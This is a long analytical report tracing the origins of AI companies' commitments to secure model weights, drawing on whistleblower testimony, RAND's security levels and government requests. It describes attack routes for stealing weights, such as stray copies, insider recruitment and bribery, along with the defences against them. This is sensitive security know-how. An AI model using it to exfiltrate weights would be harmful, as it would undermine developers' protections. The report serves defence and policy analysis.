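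*Against Aschenbrenner*, a critique posted to a forum for effective altruists, argues that Aschenbrenner's account of a national contest makes the dangerous race he describes more likely. It draws on Nathan Sears, who thought countries had failed to remove the major threats of the twentieth century because they put national security ahead of humanity's safety. This objection applies more strongly to a government AI project than to limits on who can copy the weights, since those limits also protect against criminals and terrorists.

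At a Senate hearing that September, former OpenAI board member Helen Toner said that competition with China was a real concern but that people used it as an "all-purpose excuse" to avoid regulation. She did not think Americans should treat China as about to overtake them, because it had economic problems and trouble getting advanced chips.

Some critics worried more about the drawbacks of stronger security. *Implications of the AI security gap*, a later post on the forum LessWrong, agrees with Aschenbrenner that AI companies are far from being able to stop state attackers. But it warns that stopping them would slow research a lot, including safety research. Aschenbrenner's figure of 10% does little to answer this concern, because it was an illustration, not a measurement.

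In *Peter Jordan's Quick takes*, Jordan doubted that securing AI companies was desirable. He argued that if anyone could easily steal any model, training one would bring no profit or military advantage, so few would pay for it. But Meta released Llama 2 openly after the first LLaMA had leaked, so at least one large company was willing to pay to train models that others could copy.

Aschenbrenner also had a financial reason to encourage belief in rapid progress, because by June 2024 he was launching an investment firm focused on AGI. Fortune (2025) reported that some critics dismissed him as more hype than insight and others found his ideas well packaged but not especially new, while investors credited him with unusual foresight.

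He had also worked at only one of the companies he criticised. For the others he relied on public documents, friends and rumours in San Francisco. He wrote that AI companies had "basically no" background checks or internal barriers between teams, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's statement two weeks earlier that it restricted its most valuable algorithmic secrets to staff who needed to know them. He may have exaggerated, OpenAI may have overstated its restrictions, or the company may have introduced them after firing him.

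### The Right to Warn letter

Also on 4 June 2024, thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. Eleven were current or former OpenAI employees, and the other two were a current and a former employee of Google DeepMind. Three prominent AI researchers, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, endorsed it.

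The signatories asked AI companies to make four commitments:

1. not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees have already earned;
2. to give employees an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation;
3. to let employees raise concerns publicly, provided they protect trade secrets;
4. not to retaliate against employees who publish confidential information about risks after other channels have failed.

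None of these is about model weights, and the letter does not mention theft. It lists risks ranging from inequality and misinformation to the loss of control over AI. Its closest reference to weight security is a general complaint that companies know much more than outsiders about the "adequacy of their protective measures".

The letter could still have helped security indirectly. An employee who found that hundreds of colleagues could copy a model would have had an anonymous way to tell a regulator. The fourth commitment carries a risk, because publishing a flaw also reveals it to thieves. The signatories partly addressed this by asking employees to avoid releasing confidential information unnecessarily and, once adequate private channels existed, to use those first.

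The clearest change was in employees' freedom to speak. Computing's *Staff at top AI companies sign letter calling for more transparency* reported that OpenAI said it had already reversed one policy that critics considered a barrier to openness. That summer, five senators asked the company about its employment practices and cybersecurity, setting a deadline of 13 August (Office of Senator Brian Schatz, *Letter to OpenAI*, 2024). They also wanted it to remove any other terms it could use to punish employees who raised concerns, according to ITPro Today's *Senate Democrats Demand OpenAI Detail Efforts To Make Its AI Safe*.

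Digital Watch's *OpenAI responds to US lawmakers’ concerns* reported that OpenAI promised not to enforce its non-disparagement agreements, which bar former employees from criticising the company, unless the agreement was mutual. In OpenAI's reply to the lawmakers, chief strategy officer Jason Kwon also pointed to the new Safety and Security Committee, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Says Dedicated To Safety In Letter To US Lawmakers*. OpenAI had announced the committee a week before the employees published their letter.

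### Saunders's testimony

William Saunders, who signed the letter, made the most specific public claim about weight security. He had spent three years at OpenAI researching ways to understand and control AI systems, and resigned in February 2024. On 17 September he testified to the Senate subcommittee whose leaders had questioned Meta about LLaMA.

In *Written Testimony of William Saunders*, Saunders (2024) said that OpenAI had not made internal security a priority. He said that for "long periods of time", vulnerabilities would have let him or "hundreds of other engineers" bypass access controls and steal the company's most advanced models, including GPT-4. When he delivered the statement under oath, he said "employees" instead of "engineers" (Hendrix, 2024, *Transcript*). The written wording is narrower and presumably more deliberate.

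Saunders did not say that anyone had stolen a model or that he had tested the vulnerabilities himself. He gave no dates, but GPT-4 came out in March 2023 and he left in February 2024, so at least some of the exposure probably fell within about a year of its release. As an engineer, he could have known what his own account allowed, but his figure for everyone else depends on how well he understood their permissions, which he did not explain.

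If he was right, the risk was large even if nearly everyone was honest. "Hundreds" means at least 200 people. By Nevo's arithmetic, if the company is 98% sure of each of them, the chance that none steals the model is 0.98^200, or less than 2%. If it is 99.9% sure of each, the chance is about 82%. No such theft is publicly known, which suggests that OpenAI's staff were much more trustworthy than in the 98% case, or that nobody noticed a theft.

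Saunders also told the senators why the company might have left such gaps open. He said one of its goals was "maintaining research velocity", so it was reluctant to adopt more secure systems that made extra work for researchers or slowed them down. When Jan Leike, his former manager and a leader of the superalignment team, left OpenAI, he had also listed security among the subjects that needed more attention. Leike did not publicly describe any flaw, but his complaint makes it less likely that Saunders was alone in his concern.

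OpenAI is not known to have answered Saunders's specific claim. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Oversight of AI* (2024) lists four witnesses, none of them speaking for the company. Saunders predicted that OpenAI would say it was improving, but said that he and other employees who had resigned doubted it would be ready in time. By then he had been gone for seven months and could not see first-hand how much it had improved.

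### What employees could not say

According to Saunders, OpenAI gave every departing employee a non-disparagement agreement that they had to keep secret, and those who refused to sign lost all their equity. Aschenbrenner said he refused to sign and gave up nearly a million dollars.

Such terms distort what outsiders hear. Former employees could praise security freely but had to give up money to criticize it. The scarcity of public complaints before mid-2024 is therefore weak evidence that security was good. The terms also distort in the other direction, because people willing to give up that much money are likely to be unusually worried or angry.

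Current employees also risk their jobs. All four current OpenAI employees who signed the letter did so anonymously, and Aschenbrenner's dismissal a couple of months earlier probably discouraged them from using their names.

The signatories wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws focus on illegal activity, whereas many of the risks that worried them were not yet regulated. An employee who reported poorly secured weights might therefore not have had legal protection.

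Even without non-disparagement agreements, employees still owe the company confidentiality, and a responsible person would not publish a working method for stealing a model. Saunders may therefore have left out details out of caution, but without them nobody outside OpenAI can check how serious the flaws were or whether the company has fixed them.

### Causes or commentary

Aschenbrenner wrote his memo in 2023, so it had the most time to influence OpenAI and could have affected all the security measures the company announced in May and June 2024. He did not say that the board's pressure on management led to any policy. The later restrictions on algorithmic secrets fit the memo's subject, but without its text nobody can tell whether they follow its recommendations. The memo therefore rates *timing only*. A director who served in 2023, such as Toner, might know whether it influenced policy.

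Aschenbrenner's essay came too late to have caused most of those measures. By 4 June OpenAI had already proposed encrypting weights for particular chips, running systems offline and guarding data centres, all of which resemble what he demanded. He recommended RAND's report on weight security as the best public guide, so the overlap may come from ideas that security specialists already shared. On 5 June OpenAI described the defences around its research computers. It could have rushed out that post because of the publicity, but it could not have built the defences in a day.

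The committee's recommendations in September 2024 and the new version of OpenAI's safety framework in April 2025 came late enough that the essay could have influenced them. OpenAI is not known to have credited it for either, so the essay also rates *timing only*. The Right to Warn letter gets the same rating on weaker evidence, because it contains no proposal on theft that could have been included in a later policy.

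Saunders's testimony matches OpenAI's controls much more closely. He said many people could get around access controls, and OpenAI said that access to stored weights required approval from more than one person. But OpenAI said this in June 2024, three months before he testified, and published the committee's recommendations the day before the hearing. If the flaws he described led to the controls, OpenAI must have learned of them some other way, perhaps from its own staff. Only the April 2025 framework came late enough for the testimony to have influenced it, and nothing besides the timing is known to connect the two, so the testimony rates *timing only*.

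## RAND's reports on securing model weights

Aschenbrenner and Saunders each had inside knowledge of one company, and neither published the details of a security flaw. RAND researchers interviewed senior staff from leading AI companies and compiled a much more detailed warning, which catalogued ways to steal a model's weights and controls to prevent them. Anthropic drew on this work before RAND published it, and Google DeepMind later used RAND's scale of protection. No breach or employee warning has as clear a connection to the text of a safety framework. It is less clear whether RAND gave companies a reason to protect their weights or only a way to plan and describe the protection.

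### How the researchers worked

In 2023, RAND published an interim report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav (of the security firm Pattern Labs), Ajay Karpur, Jeff Alstott and Jason Matheny. They identified about 40 attack vectors, or ways a thief could get at the weights, according to VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*. The final version, which RAND (2024) released in May, lists 38.

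The final version of *Securing AI Model Weights* (Nevo, Lahav and colleagues, 2024) relied mainly on interviews with 32 people. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, eight of them in security, and four were independent AI experts who had worked at such companies. The others were six security specialists from government, six from the security industry and two experts on insider threats.

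The authors collected possible attacks from the literature and the interviewees, then looked for a real case of each. When they found no public example, they kept the attack if most of the experts who commented on it thought it likely, or if several testified that it had happened in secret. Readers can't check that testimony, but the authors relied on it for only a small number of advanced attacks.

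The experts also judged how feasible each attack was for five classes of attacker, on a scale from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Each score is a rough estimate of how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with basic security, where success means bringing the thief closer to the weights, even if other steps remain. The authors set each score by weighing the experts' opinions rather than averaging them. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary digital break-ins but disagreed much more about spies, physical intrusion and the abilities of states.

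Some of the totals are also inconsistent. RAND says it interviewed 32 people in one chapter and 31 in another. It counts eight attacks that are probably feasible only for states, but its summary puts the number at about a dozen. At least nine attacks in its table of scores fit that description. These discrepancies matter little to a company planning its defences, but they are a reminder that the scores are informed guesses.

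### Five attackers and five levels

The security levels SL1 to SL5 correspond to the five classes of attacker, and each level includes all the controls of the levels below it. The report generally puts the defences against an attack in the lowest level whose attackers scored above 1 for it. For example, training an agent to get a job at the target company scored 1 for the three weakest classes and 3 for ordinary state operations, so under this rule the defences start at SL4.

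| Level | Attackers it should stop | Resources for one operation | Main controls it adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Encrypted weights; a log of who accesses them; multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic attacks | One skilled person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Weights kept only on servers; physical security keys; outside reviews |
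| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million; or an employee with access | Interfaces that make copying difficult; approval by several people; an insider-threat programme; two independent layers of security |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed hackers | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; protection of weights while chips use them; four independent layers |
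| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | A completely isolated network; supervised access for everyone; strict limits on suppliers; eight independent layers |

The attackers' budget rises tenfold from SL3 to SL4 and a hundredfold from SL4 to SL5. RAND estimates that the most capable states can each run more than 100 operations of the SL4 kind a year, but carry out only a handful of the SL5 kind. A company therefore has to withstand repeated SL4 attempts.

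Some invented numbers illustrate the effect of doubling the layers. If an attacker has a 50% chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through all of them is 25% with two layers, about 6% with four and 0.4% with eight. But an attacker with a 90% chance at each layer would still get through all eight 43% of the time. These figures also hold only if the layers fail independently. If one administrator can switch off three of them, an attacker can defeat all three by bribing that person.

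RAND also warns that strong defences against one kind of attack do not make up for weak defences against another. A company could spend heavily on finding software flaws and still lose its weights to someone who walks into the data centre. This makes it hard to summarise a company's security in a single number, although companies have used RAND's numbers to do so.

### A stray copy, from SL1 to SL5

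One of the 38 attacks is to find a less secure copy of the weights. A researcher might have copied them to another server for an experiment and forgotten about them. This attack scored 2 for each of the two weakest classes of attacker, 3 for criminals and insiders, and 5 for both classes of state attacker.

At SL1, the company encrypts the weights as best it can and trusts employees to keep sensitive data on its own systems. The benchmark does not include a search for stray copies.

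At SL2, a company may store the weights only on servers with access controls and encryption, never on laptops. Researchers can still make untracked copies, but every copy must follow the same rules. The company must either prevent copies that break the rules or regularly search its network for such copies.

At SL3, the company stores the weights centrally, and staff work with them through software designed to make copying difficult. Researchers can then run experiments on the model without having a copy of the weights.

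At SL4, the company isolates the storage and uses hardware to limit how fast data can leave it. The company also tries to steal its own weights, by hand and with automated tools, to find any route it has missed.

At SL5, the weights are on a network with no outside connection, and strict rules prevent even approved staff from carrying large amounts of data out of the room. RAND makes an exception for the copies that serve customers, which have to be reachable from the internet. These copies are less secure, so a thief would look for them.

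The best-known leaks, those of LLaMA and the Mistral model, both came from copies that the developer had given to outsiders. RAND cites press reports on them as examples of irreversible leaks, so the LLaMA leak could have influenced company policies indirectly, through RAND's advice. But RAND mentions the leaks only briefly, in a report that came out eight months after Anthropic's first framework, and does not present them as the reason for its work.

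### What companies could not yet achieve

In May 2024 RAND wrote that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". It did not think off-the-shelf products could protect a company's internet-connected system from a determined and capable state.

Much of the difficulty comes from the copies that serve customers. RAND recommended developing an AI version of the hardware security module, a device that banks and others use to protect cryptographic keys and that can use a key without revealing it. The AI version would hold the weights and let only the model's answers out. RAND estimated that the measures needed against the strongest attackers could take perhaps five years to develop and install. It thought companies would probably need help from national security agencies to reach SL5.

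The interviewees disagreed about how much of this was necessary. Some thought the SL3 controls would be enough against every attacker, while others doubted that any system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. Some said a company could not secure its weights without reducing the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary or impractical. As a compromise, RAND suggested letting more people use the model through interfaces that don't allow them to copy it.

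RAND was more optimistic about defending against less capable attackers. It listed eight urgent measures, such as reducing the number of people with access, gathering all copies of the weights on a few monitored systems and setting up insider-threat programmes. Companies could complete most of these measures in about a year, but leading AI companies had not yet fully implemented them. This is consistent with Saunders's claim that hundreds of people could have stolen OpenAI's models, though RAND did not say which companies had which gaps.

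RAND meant its verdict on SL5 as a reason to start early, but a company can also treat it as a reason not to promise SL5 at all. When Anthropic rewrote its policy in 2026, it recommended security at roughly SL4 for AI that could dramatically accelerate research, and it made even that a recommendation for the industry as a whole rather than a commitment to act alone. A promise to reach SL5 soon would not have been credible, but Anthropic could have committed to a dated plan for reaching it.

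### RAND in Anthropic's first framework

In version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, released in September 2023, Anthropic said it had developed its security measures for ASL-3 models in consultation with the researchers behind a forthcoming RAND report. In the appendix, it said it had based its ASL-2 measures on the report, which it attributed to Nevo and Lahav, and it described its summary of the ASL-3 measures as "based on the forthcoming RAND report". It planned to publish fuller lists of the measures it had implemented once the report was out.

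The wording of the two documents supports this account. Both Anthropic's ASL-3 list and RAND's SL3 list include "effective honeypots" (traps for intruders), limits on the number of queries from one set of credentials, and making staff aware that the company monitors their use of the weights. Anthropic wanted to "enforce security through code, limiting reliance on manual compliance", while RAND listed "enforcement of security policies through code rather than manual compliance". Two security teams working separately would be unlikely to describe so many controls in nearly the same words, even if they thought of the same ones.

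RAND's SL3 also covers the hackers, terrorists and industrial spies that ASL-3 was meant to stop. But the two scales were never identical. Anthropic's ASL-2 included a programme to detect insider threats, whereas RAND first requires one at SL3. Anthropic also promised that states could not steal an ASL-3 model without significant expense, but RAND's SL3 is not meant to stop states.

ASL-3 and SL3 moved further apart in May 2025, when Anthropic excluded employees with access to the systems that process weights from the threats ASL-3 covers. Reducing the risk from insiders is a central aim of SL3, and RAND's example of such an insider is a senior member of the research team. A company can therefore meet Anthropic's revised ASL-3 standard without meeting SL3. In the same month, however, Anthropic reported a control that goes beyond SL3, a cap on outgoing data. RAND first lists this kind of control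 at SL4, where hardware has to enforce it.

RAND's work also gives a reason to doubt how Anthropic defined the exclusion. Anthropic excluded all insiders whom a state had compromised, even those without access to the weights. But RAND points out that a recruiter can easily pose as someone else and invent a cause that appeals to the employee. An employee who thinks AI companies should be more open, for example, might help someone who claims to agree. The employee and the company may both be unaware that a state is involved, so the company can't easily tell whether its standard covers the case.

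Criminal syndicates can also use bribery. Nevo and colleagues scored it at 4 for them, the same as for standard state operations. A company that assumes only states will recruit its staff overlooks other groups it has promised to stop.

### Other companies' use of the levels

Google DeepMind has used RAND's scale most directly. According to Aschenbrenner, it still rated itself on its own scale in June 2024. By December 2025, its framework used RAND's levels. Magic drew on RAND's recommendations more generally.

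A promise that uses RAND's levels is easier to check than Meta's, which let the company judge what was practicable. If a company says it will reach SL3, an outsider can look up what RAND thinks SL3 requires and ask which controls are missing. But RAND did not intend the levels as a formal standard and expected security teams to adapt them. A company can therefore describe its security as equivalent to SL3 while leaving out controls it considers unnecessary, and no outside body decides whether it is right.

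OpenAI and Meta are not known to have adopted RAND's security levels in their frameworks. On 3 May 2024, shortly before RAND's final report, OpenAI did propose encrypting weights for particular AI chips. This is a form of confidential computing, which protects data even while a chip is processing it and was one of RAND's main recommendations. RAND's interviewees overwhelmingly agreed that confidential computing was the next important step, so the idea was already common in the industry. OpenAI could have taken it from RAND's interim report, its own engineers or a chip supplier.

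### Whether the companies influenced RAND

The companies also influenced RAND. Anthropic had used RAND's draft to write its policy, and RAND's final report cites that policy and OpenAI's beta framework. RAND designed the published levels to fit such policies, and wrote that they "align with existing voluntary policies". It thought these policies did not yet contain concrete plans for security, and offered the levels as a rough blueprint.

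Some of the controls were Anthropic's policy before they appeared in either list. In July 2023, two months before its first framework, Anthropic had recommended two-party control and two standards for secure software. RAND places approval by several people at SL3, one of the software standards at SL2 and the other at SL4. Anthropic may have suggested them during the consultation, or both Anthropic and RAND may have taken them from existing practice, since other organisations had written the software standards and two-person requirements are much older than AI.

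Of the 32 interviewees, 18 worked or had worked at a leading AI company. They also had a say in the results, because RAND showed experts the provisional scores, asked for corrections and held workshops where they could argue with one another. RAND did not list the companies. It thanked 18 experts by name without giving their employers, and others chose to stay anonymous. Those named included Paul Christiano. Anthropic wrote that its policy followed an approach he and the testing group ARC Evals were developing, so he had advised on both the policy and RAND's report.

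RAND's two formal peer reviewers worked outside AI companies, one at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, and the other at RAND. Gifts from unnamed RAND supporters funded the work.

Lahav had the clearest commercial interest. SecurityWeek described him as co-founder and chief executive of Pattern Labs, and Irregular's *Securing AI Model Weights* names him as the chief executive of Irregular. A security firm that works with AI companies can expect more business if those companies take theft more seriously. That is a reason to want independent confirmation of how urgent the most expensive controls are, but not to dismiss the controls, many of which are ordinary good practice.

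The company staff may have had mixed motives. Managers would benefit if the lower levels resembled what they already did, while security teams would benefit from a demanding list that they could use to ask for more money. RAND acknowledged that many organisations had already implemented much of its advice, especially at the lower levels, so those levels may partly reflect what companies were doing or planning. This is much less plausible for SL5, since few companies would have planned to build completely isolated networks and supervise everyone who used them.

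The anonymous interviews also make it harder to trace the influence of particular breaches. A security manager could have recommended a control because of an undisclosed intrusion they had dealt with, and RAND could have included it without knowing or reporting the reason. There is no evidence that this happened, but some intrusions were undisclosed at the time. The one at OpenAI, for instance, was still secret when the final report came out. A company policy that cites RAND therefore shows where the company found the advice, but doesn't show what experience led to it.

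### From weights to know-how

The 2024 report did not cover most of what the OpenAI hacker and Linwei Ding took. RAND focused on weights partly because they are easier to protect. Few people need to read the whole weights file, whereas an engineer can memorise the main features of a model's architecture.

In July 2026 RAND extended the approach to such know-how. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, including Nevo and Henry Bradley from the earlier report, noted that an algorithmic insight is usually spread across code, documents, messages, experiments and people's memories. A thief may need only a short conversation or a glance at a screen to learn it, so protection has to limit who knows the insight.

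RAND set out another five levels for this purpose and counted 44 attack vectors. It also reported that, between 2012 and 2023, new insights halved the computing power a language model needed to reach a fixed level of performance about every eight months. That is roughly a 2.8-fold improvement each year, close to the threefold figure Aschenbrenner used to argue for protecting such secrets.

The new report came too late to influence the promises made from 2023 to 2025. Anthropic's later plan to move more of its research into restricted environments fits RAND's advice, but the only known link between the two is their timing.

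### Source or motive

RAND wrote that its security levels "do not, in and of themselves, imply what security outcomes are required". It described a continuing debate about which models needed protection. Each company had to decide for itself whether a stolen model would be dangerous enough to justify SL3 or SL4.

Anthropic's own stated reason for that decision was that a stolen model could cause a catastrophe. Without RAND's reports, it would probably still have promised to protect its weights, but with a different and perhaps vaguer list of controls.

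A detailed plan can also make a company more willing to commit. Managers may hesitate to promise protection against criminal syndicates if they don't know what it would involve, and RAND gave them a list of measures and a rough idea of the effort required. This could have mattered for smaller developers without large security teams. However, no company is known to have said that RAND's guidance led it to make such a promise.

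This report therefore rates RAND's work a *documented link* as a source of the content of weight-security commitments at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Magic. The case is strongest for Anthropic, because it credited the authors by name and the two lists share so much wording. The rating is *timing only* for whether RAND's work led the three companies to make commitments at all. It is also *timing only* for the OpenAI and Meta frameworks, which followed RAND's interim report but are not known to have used RAND's levels.

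## Requests and commissioned warnings from governments

RAND left each company to decide which of its models needed strong protection. From July 2023, governments asked all the leading developers for some protection, in much the same words each time. These requests can explain better than an incident at one company why several companies made similar promises within months of one another. The US State Department also paid for an outside warning, a report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI described security at AI companies as poor.

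### The White House commitments

On 21 July 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration. The third was to "invest in cybersecurity and insider threat safeguards to protect proprietary and unreleased model weights". Under the commitment, set out in the White House's *Ensuring Safe Secure and Trustworthy AI* (2023), companies must treat the weights as core intellectual property and limit access to "those whose job function requires it". They must also run a "robust" programme for detecting insider threats and keep the weights in an "appropriately secure environment", to reduce the risk of "unsanctioned release".

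The clause mentions insiders but doesn't specify which outside attackers the protection should stop, and each company can decide what counts as "appropriately secure". The companies promised to protect only unreleased weights, so Meta could sign three days after releasing Llama 2's weights. Ee and O’Brien note in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context* that the text covers models "more powerful than the current industry frontier". Read literally, that included GPT-4's successors but not GPT-4 itself, which Saunders later said hundreds of OpenAI employees could have stolen.

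Eight more companies made the commitments that September, and the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments September 2023* (2023) kept the same clause on weights. In its announcement, *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), the White House called the commitments a "bridge to government action" and said it was preparing an executive order. The companies could therefore expect government rules, which gave them a reason to show that voluntary promises worked.

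Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy a week after that announcement. Two of the policy's measures for existing models, limits on access and an insider-threat programme, are also in the White House clause. Anthropic credited its list to RAND's draft, but it promised the insider-threat programme one level earlier than the programme appears in RAND's published scale. The White House commitment would explain the difference, though RAND may instead have moved the measure between its draft and the final report.

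The connection is clearer at OpenAI. It published the commitments on its site as *Moving AI governance forward* and mentioned them in the introduction to its framework that December. In October 2023 and February 2025, it presented its security work as progress on the commitments.

### Britain's request and the answers

The British government asked frontier AI companies to publish their safety policies before its AI Safety Summit on 1 and 2 November 2023. It also published *Emerging Processes for Frontier AI Safety* (2023), a catalogue of nine practices, to help people read those policies. The government noted that many leading companies had already committed to six of the practices in July, including security for model weights, so its request on weights largely built on the American one.

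The British chapter on weights covers more than the White House clause. It advises companies to protect prompts, training data and records of a model's dangerous capabilities as well as the weights. It recommends checking the security of suppliers, logging what users send to a model (because some attacks rely on repeated queries) and screening contract workers as well as permanent staff. It also says a company's board should be responsible for security, and lists hostile states among the threats.

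The document also recommends assessing a model's risks before training it. A company may plan never to release a dangerous model, but the model can still do harm if someone steals or leaks it.

However, the government wrote that it was not "suggesting or mandating any particular combination of policies". A company could satisfy the request by publishing what it already did, and Anthropic did roughly that for weights. Its answer, *Security controls including securing model weights*, consists of a few sentences and a link to a blog post, apparently the one in which it had recommended two-party control in July. OpenAI's statement for the summit described investment in safeguards against insiders, which it had also promised the White House in July. The request got both companies to answer in public, but there is little sign that it led either company to promise more than it already had.

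The companies also influenced the British government, which listed nine safety practices. Under the first, "responsible capability scaling", a company would set risk thresholds in advance, commit to safeguards for each and prepare to pause if the safeguards weren't ready. Anthropic had published a similar policy under nearly the same name the month before, and the government said that some companies were already following the practices it listed. Its document may still have spread the idea to others, since OpenAI published its own framework less than two months later and referred to similar policies elsewhere.

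### The duty to report

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, required developers of the most powerful models to tell the federal government who owned and held the weights and what physical and cybersecurity measures protected them. This duty had legal force, whereas the commitments to the White House and the British request were voluntary.

The order required companies to report how they protected their model weights but set no minimum standard, so a company with weak security could comply by describing it accurately. But few managers would want to tell federal officials that hundreds of employees could copy their best model, so the requirement gave them a reason to fix such problems first. Because the reports went only to the government, outsiders can't tell whether companies did so.

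RAND may also have influenced the companies through the order. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a hostile article that draws on reporting by Politico, says RAND heavily shaped the order. If so, some of the apparent government influence on the companies may have started with the same researchers whose security advice Anthropic was using.

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. About two weeks later, Meta published its first framework and Google DeepMind its second. This is only modest evidence that the order was not their main reason for publishing, because both companies had presumably finished most of the drafting by January. But they had another reason to publish then, because they had agreed to a deadline.

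### The Seoul deadline

At the AI summit in Seoul on 21 May 2024, the UK and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had each agreed to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in France (*Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024*). The sixteen included all seven American companies in the first group to go to the White House, and newcomers such as France's Mistral, South Korea's Naver and China's Zhipu.

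The Seoul text repeats the White House promise on weights almost word for word in a list of current best practices. Each company also has to set thresholds for severe risk and explain how it will keep its models within them, including by "implementing robust security controls for unreleased model weights". This made weight security, a separate promise in the White House text, part of what a safety framework should contain. The White House commitments covered only models that surpass the most advanced ones, and the Seoul commitments added models that match them.

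Anthropic and OpenAI published their first frameworks in 2023, before the Seoul text asked other companies to do the same, so the deadline can't explain them. Google DeepMind published its first version on 17 May 2024, four days before the announcement. It may have wanted something to show at the summit, but it was not yet working to the deadline. The summit also helps explain why OpenAI first described its restrictions on algorithmic secrets on 21 May, in an update written for it.

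The deadline is a much better explanation for the February 2025 publications. Meta published its framework on 3 February and Google DeepMind published its second version on 4 February. The French summit opened in Paris on 10 February, 265 days after the Seoul announcement. If a company published on a random day in that period, the chance that it would publish in the last seven days would be 7/265, or about 2.6%. Suppose that half of all companies working to a deadline publish in the final week (an invented figure). Publication in that week would then make the odds that the deadline set the date about 19 times higher (0.5/0.026). In the earlier example, a revision within six months of an incident made the odds of a causal link only 1.3 times higher.

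The deadline also explains the date of Google DeepMind's second version better than the superseding indictment against Ding does, even though the indictment came on the same day.

The deadline had less influence on what the companies promised. Google DeepMind used RAND's security levels, while Meta promised protection only as far as it was feasible and commercially practicable. The Seoul text doesn't define "robust" narrowly enough to rule out either approach. By METR's count of published policies in December 2025, at least eight of the twenty eventual signatories had missed the deadline by ten months.

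### The Gladstone report

In October 2022 the State Department's Bureau of International Security and Nonproliferation, which deals with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, invited bids for a report to help it decide whether to monitor AI as well. Gladstone AI, a four-person company that briefs officials on AI, won the $250,000 contract, according to TIME's *U.S. Must Move ‘Decisively’ to Avert ‘Extinction-Level’ Threat From AI*. It delivered the 247-page report on 26 February 2024 and published it on 11 March.

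Harris, Harris and Beall spent thirteen months on the work and drew on conversations with more than 200 people, according to the report's executive summary, *Defense in Depth* (2024). These people included officials from the United States, Britain and Canada, staff at cloud providers, security specialists, and "formal and informal contacts" at the leading AI companies. The three concluded that competition was pushing the companies to neglect security, and that someone could steal the most advanced models and use them against the United States.

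The full report was blunter, saying that many technical staff at AI companies privately judged security at many of those companies "inadequate to resist a sustained IP exfiltration campaign by a sophisticated attacker", according to TIME's *Employees at Top AI Labs Fear Safety Is an Afterthought, Report Says*. Unless the US government helped directly, the report said, attempts to steal models would probably succeed, "if they have not already".

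In addition to better security, Gladstone recommended that the government create a federal agency to license advanced AI, set a legal limit on the computing power anyone could use to train a model, and urgently consider a ban on publishing the weights of powerful models, possibly punishable by prison. It measured the trade-offs by "breakout" time, meaning how long someone would need to train a model from scratch that matched the best in existence. Its example rules aimed to keep that time at 18 months for a model like GPT-4, even under worst-case assumptions. Someone who stole the weights wouldn't need to train a model, so limits on training would delay a thief very little unless companies also secured their weights.

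In June 2024 the Harris brothers told The Washington Times (2024) that AI researchers worked on laptops in coffee shops and that some people ran experiments on models without proper supervision. They had also heard through an employee that a company security official wasn't worried about Chinese theft because no Chinese model had matched his company's work in public rankings. Gladstone found this baffling, since a spy service has good reason not to reveal what it has stolen.

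The official's reasoning was poor, but Gladstone's claims are hard to check. Edouard Harris told the newspaper that American AI work was "being stolen on a routine basis", but he gave no example of a stolen model. If thieves hide what they take, the absence of known thefts is weak evidence of good security, but it doesn't support Harris's claim of routine theft.

### Unnamed employees

Gladstone didn't name the employees who criticised their companies, or the companies themselves. This protected people who feared losing their influence, but readers can't tell whether the complaints were about one careless company or several, and a company can't rebut a complaint that may not be about it. Google DeepMind told The Washington Times only that safety had always been central to its work, and OpenAI and Anthropic didn't respond.

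The employees who spoke to Gladstone were probably also more worried than their colleagues. Jeremie Harris told TIME that his team had become a "de-facto clearing house" for researchers who doubted that their companies would avoid catastrophe. As a hypothetical example, if four companies each had 1,000 technical staff and 3% of them thought security was dangerously weak, those 120 people would be more than enough sources for a report, even though the other 97% disagreed. A worried minority can still be right, especially if it includes the people who know the systems best, as Harris said it often did.

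Gladstone was more careful with some of its other findings. It asked experts at the companies to estimate the chance that an AI incident in 2024 would have global and irreversible effects, and their answers ranged from 4% to 20%. According to Egan's *AI could pose ‘extinction-level’ threat to humans and the US must intervene*, Gladstone's report described these estimates as informal and probably biased. The same caution should apply to private opinions about security.

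RAND and Saunders later described similar weaknesses, which makes Gladstone's account more plausible. But the three warnings may not be independent. Nobody outside Gladstone knows whether its sources included any of RAND's 32 interviewees or the OpenAI employees who later spoke in public.

### Criticism of the report

Much of the criticism concerned the remedies. Greg Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, told TIME that the government was "extremely unlikely" to outlaw training AI models above a threshold unless an outside shock changed its approach. He sympathized with the concern about open weights but asked whether a ban would just move developers to Europe.

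David Bader, a data scientist at the New Jersey Institute of Technology, said in TheStreet's *Expert on government-commissioned AI threat report* (2024) that there was "a lot of hype" but also "a lot of real-world threats".

The Daily Beast attacked the motives behind the report. It linked Edouard Harris to effective altruism, a movement in which many people worry that AI could end humanity. As evidence, it cited his years of posts on the forum LessWrong and an earlier collaboration with a research institute that shares that worry. It also pointed out that the report's release doubled as publicity for Americans for AI Safety, a political committee that Mark Beall, the third author, had left Gladstone to start. The committee launched on the day the report came out.

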